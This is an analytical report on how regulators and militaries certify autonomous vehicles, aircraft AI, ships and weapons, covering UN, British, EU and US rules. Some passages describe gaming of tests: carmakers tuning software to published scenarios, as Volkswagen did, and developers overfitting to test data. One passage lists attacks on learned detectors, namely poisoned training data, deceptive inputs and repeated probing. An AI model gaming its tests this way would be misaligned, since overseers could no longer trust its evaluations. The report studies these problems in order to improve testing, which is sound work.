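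Members of the 1958 treaty can still block the new regulation, No. 185, before it takes effect. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave them six months to object. Blocking it would take objections from more than a fifth of them, or at least 13 of the 62 members that The Korea Herald counts. More than half of the members voted in June, all in favour, so the regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. Individual members can still decline to apply it.

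Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, describes what a manufacturer has to provide:

- a description of the operating domain, including the types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic
- a safety management system that covers the vehicle from design to use on the road, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company
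- a safety case showing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk"
- results from test tracks, real roads and simulation, with evidence that the simulation is credible
- a way to monitor vehicles in service, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities
- a recorder on the vehicle for safety data, in a standard format and with protection against tampering.

The approval authority examines this material and can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The performance requirements are not quantified. One is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no finite set of tests can establish.

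GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of UN meeting records, reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group described the UN rules on automated driving as relying more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reports than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

That leaves a lot to the judgement of the authority that grants the approval. In reply to a question from Switzerland, the British representative said the rules on authorities' competence applied only to the country granting the approval, not to countries that receive an approved vehicle. If the approving country accepts a weak safety case, cars approved on that basis can go on sale across the treaty area. Shared guidance on what counts as good evidence would help, but it is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)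 gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting it, about two months after manufacturers can probably start applying for approval.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal from the engineering association SAE to clarify what should happen after a collision during the manufacturer's own tests. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the automated system played a part, show before approval how it had dealt with that cause. This is a sensible use of test failures, though it requires an honest record of every run.

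The European Union already had its own approval rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They combine tests with documents from the manufacturer, and national approval authorities or the technical bodies they appoint assess both. Unlike the UN rules, they include a suggested target of one death per ten million hours of operation, which manufacturers may replace with another measure if they can justify it. By the formula for failure-free testing, showing that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. The target can guide the design, but authorities will not be able to confirm it by driving before they approve the car.

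China has written a mandatory national standard that is based on the UN draft but is more detailed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, new vehicle types must comply from July 2027 and all types from July 2028.

### Great Britain and the careful driver

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. It requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall.

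The phrase resembles one in British criminal law, where a court decides whether someone's driving fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court can decide that from video and witness testimony. Turning the phrase into a crash rate is much harder, because careful drivers' mileage is unknown. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, a company would need 550 million miles without a death to demonstrate the same level of safety, twice the distance in RAND's calculation.

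Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State must authorise a vehicle before it can drive itself on British roads, and a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. If nobody aboard is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Such a law might deter a company from submitting an incomplete crash report like Cruise's.

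Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects Britain to use the UN rules for the technical part of approval and its own rules for authorisation, licensing and supervision in use. The government still has to set out much of the detail in further regulations. It has been aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

### Self-certification in the United States

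American manufacturers certify their own vehicles by declaring, before sale, that they meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA can later test the vehicles, investigate defects and seek recalls. By law these standards must be objective, so most are product standards like the one for brakes. No federal standard covers how well an automated system drives, so a driverless car could meet every standard and still run red lights. Its maker would not have to show a federal official any evidence about its driving before putting it on the road.

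States fill part of the gap. California requires permits, which is how its regulator was able to stop Cruise's driverless taxis in 2023.

Federal activity in 2026 has not changed this arrangement. NHTSA asked for public comment on the UN draft in January, and the United States voted for the rules in June. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 treaty should then begin a national process to adopt some or all of them. A country that decides it can't do so sends a written explanation. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law, though the text may still influence what American regulators regard as good evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with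 a federal framework.

NHTSA has been adapting its older vehicle standards, many of which assume a driver. *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 of them apply to unusual designs, including automated vehicles. This work may make it easier to sell a car without a brake pedal, but it won't provide evidence of whether the car detects pedestrians.

### Aviation and learned components

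An airliner type can't enter service until an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has certified it. For the software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a process standard from 2011. They first give each piece of software a level based on the worst that could happen if it failed. Level A, for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the person who did the work must check 30 of them. The manufacturer provides its plans, requirements, test results and records that trace each requirement to the code and back. The authority's specialists review a selection of this evidence and delegate some of the checking to approved people, who often work for the manufacturer.

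Tracing code back to requirements helps identify code that may do something nobody wanted. But neither tracing nor code coverage reveals much about a neural network. A team could meet every DO-178C objective for the code that runs the network, and so show that the computer does the arithmetic correctly, even if the network has learned to mistake a taxiway for a runway.

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI, in *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*. The rules would add what EASA calls learning assurance. A manufacturer would have to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, record how it trained the model, test the model on separate data, and test it again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. It would also have to show that the crew can understand and supervise the output.

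A hypothetical camera system that helps pilots line up with a runway might have to handle four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and six kinds of runway, which make 120 combinations. A set of 60,000 pictures would average 500 per combination but could still include none of a snowy runway at dusk. Under EASA's approach, the manufacturer has to find that gap and either fill it or rule out landings in those conditions.

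Filling this gap will still leave the camera system far short of aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For now, a manufacturer would do better to use a learned component where its errors do little harm or where a simpler component can catch them. EASA's proposal is consistent with this approach, since it covers only AI that assists people or works in a team with them.

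The public could comment on the proposal until 10 February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general rules to aircraft, air traffic control and other parts of aviation, so the first does not give an aircraft maker a complete route to certification.

A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been writing an industry standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, to go with such rules. The draft treats the trained model and the software around it as one unit. It covers requirements, data, training and testing, and leaves the ordinary code to DO-178C. Its first version is for models that stop learning before they go into service. The standard was still a draft at the end of 2025. Until the authorities accept a published version, manufacturers have to agree their evidence for learned components with the authority case by case.

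### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) says the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to come into force in January 2032. The code is meant to make these ships as safe as conventional ones. A human master stays responsible for the ship even when not aboard.

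DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) adds that the code sets goals and the functions needed to meet them, without prescribing particular technology. Approval requires a risk assessment. The flag state (the country that registers the ship) certifies both the ship and the remote centre that controls it. The code also covers single functions, so it can apply to a crewed ship with an automatic navigation system.

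It applies only to cargo ships, so it does not cover the hypothetical patrol boat. A navy could still adopt parts of it, such as the rule that the master must be able to intervene.

DNV is a classification society, a private organisation that inspects ships and writes technical rules for them. Flag states often authorise these societies to carry out checks on their behalf. DNV's guidelines for autonomous ships start with a description of the intended operation, including how the ship responds to failures. The next steps are a risk analysis, design checks, tests of the control software against a simulator, and sea trials. The shipowner or shipyard pays for this work, just as a car manufacturer pays the technical body it hires to test a car. In both cases, the authority needs a way to check these organisations' work.

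IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to collect data from ships that use the voluntary code. The working group that will design this phase was not due to resume work until December 2026, five months after the code took effect. DNV notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the phase is complete.

Even a complete data set may be small, because few such ships exist. If twenty ships operated for five years without a serious accident, that would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that each ship's annual chance of one is at most about 3 per cent. Conventional cargo ships sink far less often than that. The data will probably be more useful for finding problems, such as lost radio links or confused handovers between ship and shore, than for comparing accident rates.

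### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. These requirements don't apply directly to cars, aircraft or ships' equipment. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes rules under each sector's existing laws, and EASA's proposal is partly a response to this. The requirements do apply directly to some related systems, such as AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic.

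An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including traffic management, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

The Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as a planning aid used only by an army. If the company that makes the planning aid also sells it to a civil rescue service, the Act can apply to that use.

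### The sectors compared

| Sector | Evidence before service | Who checks it | Numerical safety target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, UN rules | Safety case, audits of the management system, results from tracks, roads and simulation | One national approval authority, whose decision other members of the 1958 treaty accept | None |
| Roads, Great Britain | Probably much the same, plus evidence about the responsible company | The Secretary of State | None in the Act |
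| Roads, US federal rules | A declaration that the vehicle meets the standards, none of which covers automated driving | The manufacturer, and later NHTSA if it investigates | None for automated driving |
| Airliners | Plans, requirements, traces to code and test results, with records of data and training proposed for learned components | The aviation authority, with some work delegated to the manufacturer | One catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but without a calculated rate for software |
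| Cargo ships | Description of the operation, risk assessment, software tests and sea trials | The flag state, often through a classification society | None; as safe as a conventional ship |

Aviation authorities get the most detailed evidence, but their method works worst for learned components. The UN road rules can accommodate almost any technology because the manufacturer has to argue that its evidence is good enough. The authority then needs staff who can judge that argument, and some countries will have very few people who can.

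### What a certificate does not show

A certificate shows that an authorised body found, from the evidence it reviewed, that a particular design or organisation met the requirements. It doesn't give the probability of failure, and both the requirements and the evidence may omit something important.

The Boeing 737 MAX 8 received US certification in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS followed hand-written rules and had no learned components. Boeing had tested in a simulator whether pilots could cope with the nose-down movement, but the NTSB found in 2019 that these tests left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. The tests were therefore easier than the conditions the two crews faced.

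People may also assume an approval covers more than it does. The UN rules don't apply to driver-assistance systems, but the FIA (the world federation of motoring organisations) warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake advanced hands-free systems for self-driving ones and stop paying attention.

Regulators still have good reasons to rely on process evidence. The main one, which the European Commission gives for its 2022 rules, is that automated driving is too complex for tests alone to show that a system is safe. Process evidence is also available before a system carries passengers. An audit can examine whether a company investigates near misses and fixes their causes, which matters for dangers nobody has met yet. Manufacturers can also design a product to pass a fixed test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the official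 emissions test and reduce their pollution during it. A car maker could similarly tune its software to 20 published traffic scenarios, perhaps without meaning to cheat.

Critics reply that nobody knows how much a good process improves safety. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to strong prior beliefs applies here too, because a company that completes all 71 objectives has done a lot of careful work, but no one can convert that work into a failure rate. Auditors also depend heavily on documents the company wrote, as the Nimrod's reviewers did. And if two authorities disagree about whether a risk is "unreasonable", they have no number to settle the argument. Measured outcomes avoid these problems. Waymo's record on injury crashes is better evidence about such crashes than an audit of its management system could be, and its value as evidence doesn't depend on the quality of the company's paperwork.

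Regulators can't measure outcomes until somebody has been exposed to the risk. When they first permit a vehicle to drive without a person aboard, they therefore have little choice but to use process evidence, along with tests and supervised driving.

Critics have a much stronger case once the cars are on the road. A regulator could approve a hundred cars on process evidence and allow more only if their injury record was good enough. By RAND's figures, if those cars injured nobody, they could show within a few months that their rate of reported injuries was no higher than the human rate. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a decade, and until then claims about fatal crashes would depend on process evidence and simulation. The regulator would also have to make companies report their mileage.

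## Military testing rules and approval

Civil regulators judge other organisations' products, but a defence ministry often buys, tests, approves and uses the same system. Any independence must then come from giving these jobs to different people within the ministry, so it matters who holds the test data and who can overrule the testers.

If the US Navy bought an armed version of the patrol boat, with a gun and a learned detector that finds the gun's targets, two sets of Department of Defense rules would apply before it entered service, one for operational testing and one for autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

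### Four sets of data

DoD's manual on operational testing, which took effect in December 2024, divides the data for a learned component into four sets.

| Data set | Who has it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, with access for testers | Teaching the model |
| Validation | Developers, with access for testers | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting the training |
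| Test | Developers and testers | Measuring what the finished model can and can't do |
| Independent test | Testers only | Judging how the model would perform in operations |

Developers who can see the test pictures may tune the detector to them, even unintentionally. For example, they might train 30 versions and keep the one with the highest score. Some of that version's lead will be due to luck, as might be true of a winner in the DASH experiments. A fair estimate of its performance requires pictures that weren't used to choose it.

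An independent set can also lose its independence through use. Suppose the boat's detector misses 12 of 200 kayaks in the testers' pictures. The testers have to report the weakness, but if they hand over the 12 pictures, the developers can train on them. The next version might then find all 200 kayaks and still miss 6 per cent of kayaks elsewhere. The testers should describe the problem, withhold the pictures and test the next version on new ones. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps, and for a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data.

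Testers need access to the training data to check that none of it appears in the independent test set. They can also measure how much the two sets differ, which the manual suggests as one sign of an adequate test. The manual also suggests comparing the test data with the environment where the system will operate, because pictures of Norwegian fjords, for example, could differ greatly from the training set and still be a poor test for a boat bound for the Persian Gulf.

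Training the same model twice on the same data can produce two different detectors, because training involves chance. According to the manual, testers should allow for this. If five training runs produce detectors that miss between 2 and 6 per cent of kayaks, the navy has to test the one it will install, because that detector's miss rate may differ from the average of the five.

### The boat and its users

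A boat can perform badly even if its detector works well, so the manual requires tests of the model together with the other components and the people who use them. Testers have to install the model on the planned hardware or in a suitable simulation and check whether compressing it to fit the hardware has changed its behaviour.

Testers also have to attack the system. An enemy might corrupt its training data, feed its detector deceptive inputs, or query the system repeatedly to learn how it works. The manual lists all of these attacks for survivability and lethality testing.

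User testing measures whether users can predict what the system will do, even outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. For the boat, testers could pause a simulated patrol 40 times and ask the operator what the boat will do next. Suppose the operator answers correctly 28 out of 30 times when the boat is within its operating domain, but only four out of 10 times when it is outside it. The overall score is 80 per cent, even though the operator is wrong 60 per cent of the time when the boat most needs supervision.

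Before fielding, the programme must also decide which changes will require new tests once the system is in service, such as a new sensor or a different threat. Testers must support methods for detecting changes in the incoming data and for reverting to an earlier version if the current one performs badly.

### The AI that the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. DoD intends to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature.

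The exclusion leaves out some of the systems that most need testing. Heron Systems' winning agent in the AlphaDogfight contest was trained by reinforcement learning, and a planning agent built on a language model is generative AI. A service can still test and field such systems, but its testers have to devise more of the method themselves, and programme managers under time pressure have fewer rules to follow.

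The four data sets don't fit these systems well. An agent that learns by reinforcement in a simulator creates much of its own experience, so its developers can't hand over a fixed set of training pictures. Testers could instead hold back whole scenarios from training. A planning problem may have dozens of acceptable answers, so testing a planning agent requires judges who can recognise a good plan they hadn't thought of.

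DoD's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers developmental testing, which can't replace a test with ordinary sailors and an opponent trying to fool the detector, so the guidebook doesn't fill this gap.

### The operational test office

Each US military service has its own agency for operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, oversees their work on major programmes. By law, a major weapon cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. For programmes under the office's oversight, the director must approve any exception to the manual.

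In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. He also ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

The cut's effect on testing is harder to measure than the saving. Fewer staff could mean that the office spends less time on paperwork, or that nobody questions a weak test plan. A drop in reported faults could mean better weapons or less thorough reviews. It would be more useful to compare the share of serious faults found only after fielding before the cut with the share after it. Collecting that data would take years, because many of the weapons whose tests the smaller office reviewed have not been used much yet.

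### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012 and had its last major revision in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A gun on a self-steering patrol boat is not autonomous in this sense if a sailor chooses each target.

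According to the Department of War's summary, the directive requires a weapon to have performed suitably and reliably "under realistic conditions". Its design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The full text requires testing against an adaptive enemy. It also requires that the weapon can keep an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. Changes after operational testing require further tests to check that the safety features still work.

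The directive sets no maximum error rate. This is defensible, because a mistake by an underwater drone in an empty minefield has very different consequences from a mistake by a gun in a harbour. But without a set limit, whoever reviews the weapon must judge what counts as "realistic" and "appropriate".

An autonomous weapon needs two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve at the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. SOFREP reports that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments don't need these reviews. Flights like those of the X-62A can therefore go ahead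 without them.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though they still need testing. One is a supervised system that defends a crewed ship or base against a sudden attack by missiles or other objects. There may be no time for a person to approve each shot, and armed forces have used such systems for decades. But the Patriot, a broadly similar weapon, shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, so experience with this kind of weapon doesn't make every such system safe.

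The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. A measure summarised by AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and to state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress can then object, but the weapon may already be in use.

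### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. News coverage up to early December mentions no new text, so the 2023 directive presumably remains in force. No published wording shows whether the test requirements will change.

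The presidential memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. For a patrol boat, reliability could mean finding vessels in the waves and visibility its designers planned for, while robustness would also cover finding them in a storm. The definition doesn't specify how bad the storm should be or how far performance may fall, so testers would have to decide both before setting a pass mark.

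The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. If these cover generative AI, they could fill part of the gap in the manual. Agencies are to publish them only "where appropriate". A plan for computing facilities is to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is meant to keep suppliers from interfering with a system during a mission, but it could also keep test evidence from becoming out of date. Without it, a supplier could quietly replace a language model and leave the military with test results for a model it no longer had.

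The definition of an autonomous weapon could matter more than any change to the test rules, because it determines which systems get the senior reviews. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS wants the military to treat the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system. If one program finds a truck, another recommends a strike and a third assigns a drone, a narrow definition would count only the drone as the weapon, so the review could miss an error in the first program.

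### The argument over speed

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 aims to speed up approval of weapons and sensors for defence against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials should give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

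The memo also tells commanders to count delay as a risk, which is right. Suppose two more months of testing would leave a base without an interceptor, and enemy drones would kill one person there on average in that time. The interceptor would halve that number, so waiting would lead to an average of 0.5 extra deaths. But suppose the interceptor has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that would bring down a friendly helicopter with 10 people aboard, and the extra tests would find it. Fielding the interceptor at once would then lead to an average of one extra death, twice as many as waiting. If the chance of the fault were below 5 per cent, fielding it at once would lead to fewer deaths than waiting.

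Supporters of longer testing can reply that nobody can know whether the interceptor's failure rate is above or below 5 per cent without testing it. Early tests may reduce the doubt only a little. After twenty engagements without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. However, there is usually an option between full use and none. An interim approval could let the base use the interceptor straight away, provided it is switched off whenever helicopters are flying, while testers look for the fault. This would provide much of the protection at less risk.

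Reusing another service's test results saves time with little loss if the conditions match. A radio jammer that worked safely at a remote desert base might disrupt an airport beside another base, even if both bases face the same drones. An official who accepts the earlier results should have to name the differences between the two sites and explain why they don't matter.

The Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons rely even more on experience in use. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) says the aim is to fix a buying system that can't keep pace with technology. In October the two leaders of Project Agincourt, which is setting up the command, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand or cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* also quotes their promise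 that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

That is a good principle, since units may reject a weapon that met its specification. But people then discover a weapon's faults while depending on it in combat, and nobody may record the failures, as the drone figures from Ukraine show. The project would get more from all three sources if it set minimum standards beforehand and logged every run, including failures.

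The new structure may also bring testers closer to the people who want the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects one office to handle developmental testing and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a new robotics command its own operational test authority. Testers in such a command would know the operators' needs well, but their commander would be judging weapons the command had asked for. An outside office could provide a check if it had all the data and enough staff to review them.

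Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations is 1 October 2027.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, foresees AI determining targets, but he told a conference that people must have confidence it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

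### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. The project, Agent Network, links AI agents so commanders can get information faster. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Another official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements appear in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report.

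The same report describes a revised targeting doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems. The officials were describing present systems, so the doctrine doesn't contradict them, but evidence from systems in which a person starts each action may not apply to systems in which AI does.

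Even the current commitment is hard to test as stated, because a commander could approve every strike and still exercise little judgement. The commitment does not specify how long officers must have for each decision or how many planted errors they should catch.

Tools like these may also fall outside the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 because a person makes the final decision. If they use language models, the operational test manual doesn't cover them either. They could influence far more strikes than a single autonomous weapon while facing less specific rules.

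### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. AP reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit use in fully autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued in February that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons in principle.

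President Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented and coercive. Anthropic sued, but by 1 October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on C4ISRNET.

Part of the dispute is about who should decide how the military uses a product, which test results can't settle. The Pentagon can argue that elected leaders and military commanders answer for the use of force, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic can argue that a company knows its model's weaknesses and may refuse to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe.

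Tests could help assess a weapon's reliability, since a weapon can be lawful to use and still work badly. "Reliable enough" has to be defined for a particular task, with a stated limit. A model that guides an interceptor towards drones over open sea might meet a standard there that it would fail in a town. Testers could measure wrong engagements in each setting, with and without an enemy trying to deceive the model, and compare the results with those of the crews or older software it would replace. The manual excludes generative AI, which makes this harder because the two sides have no agreed official procedure to use.

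A supplier might exaggerate a danger to support its contract terms, and a customer might understate one to get a capability sooner. An independent test with a pass mark set in advance would therefore be stronger evidence than either side's assurances.

### Britain and the duty holder

Britain's rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936. Its standard for human involvement is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. American policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Testers can't measure any of these phrases directly. For the patrol boat, a British team might turn oversight into a requirement that the supervisor can stop the boat within five seconds and correctly does so in 95 per cent of staged emergencies.

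That evidence must often satisfy a duty holder, a named senior officer or official who is personally responsible for the risk to life from an activity. The armed forces adopted this arrangement for aviation after the Nimrod Review found that responsibility was spread too widely. The duty holder must ensure that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and must stop the activity if it isn't.

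Duty holders have a strong reason to ask difficult questions because they are personally responsible, but they may not be able to understand the answers. A duty holder for the patrol boat may have commanded ships for 20 years and still be unable to tell whether 3,000 recorded approaches are a fair test of its detector. The duty holder needs advisers who don't work for the supplier, and enough time to send weak evidence back.

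Autonomy also blurs the distinction in British military safety between engineers showing that equipment is safe to operate and trained people operating it safely. If a boat makes its own decisions, its software is part of the equipment and, in effect, also does the operator's job. One proposal is to certify such a system as "safe to operate itself safely". The certificate would cover its decisions as well as its engine and hull.

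Such a certificate would need more testing than a skipper's licence. A trainee skipper passes examinations and spends time at sea under supervision. Examiners can take many of the trainee's abilities for granted, such as recognising a boat painted an unusual colour, but they can't do that with a learned detector. A skipper also keeps the licence while gaining experience, whereas retrained software may lose an ability it had before.

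A skipper's licence covers one person, but a software certificate could cover a hundred boats. Testers can examine the software much more thoroughly than they could each skipper, because they only have to do it once. However, any fault they miss will be on all hundred boats. The certificate should therefore name the software version and operating domain, and operators should start by using the software on only a few boats.

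The Ministry of Defence describes its test and evaluation reforms in the 2026 update of its plan. The reforms could help duty holders most by giving them results they can compare between systems, including results from synthetic ranges like the one in Project Zeus.

### Legal reviews of weapons

Under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is bound by this treaty. The United States hasn't joined it, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

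Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. For most weapons, the last question is mainly about accuracy, such as whether a shell lands within 20 metres of its aiming point, because a person has already chosen the target. An autonomous weapon chooses the target itself, so the lawyers also need evidence of how well it recognises targets, for example whether it can tell a barracks from a school.

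An overall accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose a weapon recognises 98 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. In a trial with equal numbers of each, 98 per cent of the trucks it selects are military. On a road where only one truck in 50 is military, it selects on average 0.98 military trucks and 49 × 0.02 = 0.98 civilian trucks out of every 50, so half of the trucks it selects are civilian even though its error rates are the same.

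The lawyers therefore need the weapon's error rates and an estimate of the traffic where commanders will use it. They also need to know how the errors change with weather, damage and disguise, whether the weapon can recognise people who are surrendering or wounded, and whether it stays within its set time and area. With this evidence, they might approve the weapon for a stretch of sea without civilian ships but forbid its use on a public road.

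Ten days may be enough to review a simple jammer or a weapon similar to one the lawyers already know. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the information they need, so the deadline needn't shorten the tests. But someone under pressure may define the necessary information too narrowly. If the supplier provides only the 98 per cent result from the balanced trial, the lawyers could finish on time and miss the problem.

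Retraining a detector can change both its false-positive and false-negative rates, so a legal review should state which version it covers. Lawyers may not have to repeat the full review after every update, but they should see the new error rates before the weapon goes back into use.

In September 2026, American and Russian delegates got requirements for weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a draft UN text, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post. The draft also lost a requirement for a person to verify targets identified by AI. States must still follow the existing law of war, but the draft no longer includes a common standard of reliability for them to test against.

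### What outsiders cannot check

The Pentagon publishes its test manual and its directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, but outsiders usually can't see whether it followed them for a particular weapon. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the Directive 3000.09 review of any specific system. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a weapon passed the review, received a waiver or never needed a review.

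Some of the rules are not public. The revised targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the military hasn't released it. The June 2026 memorandum provides for a classified annex, and the new test methods may be partly classified. Notices to Congress about waivers can also have a classified annex.

Some of this secrecy is justified, but the Pentagon could publish how many weapons went through the senior reviews each year, how many it rejected, how many received waivers, and how many tests used data the developers had never seen. These totals would not reveal a particular weapon's weaknesses to an enemy.

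They also wouldn't show whether the tests were good. To judge that, someone from outside the programme, such as a congressional committee with technical staff or a public auditor, has to read the classified results. Government auditors did this for the Patriot missile after the Gulf War and found strong evidence for far fewer successes than the President had publicly claimed.
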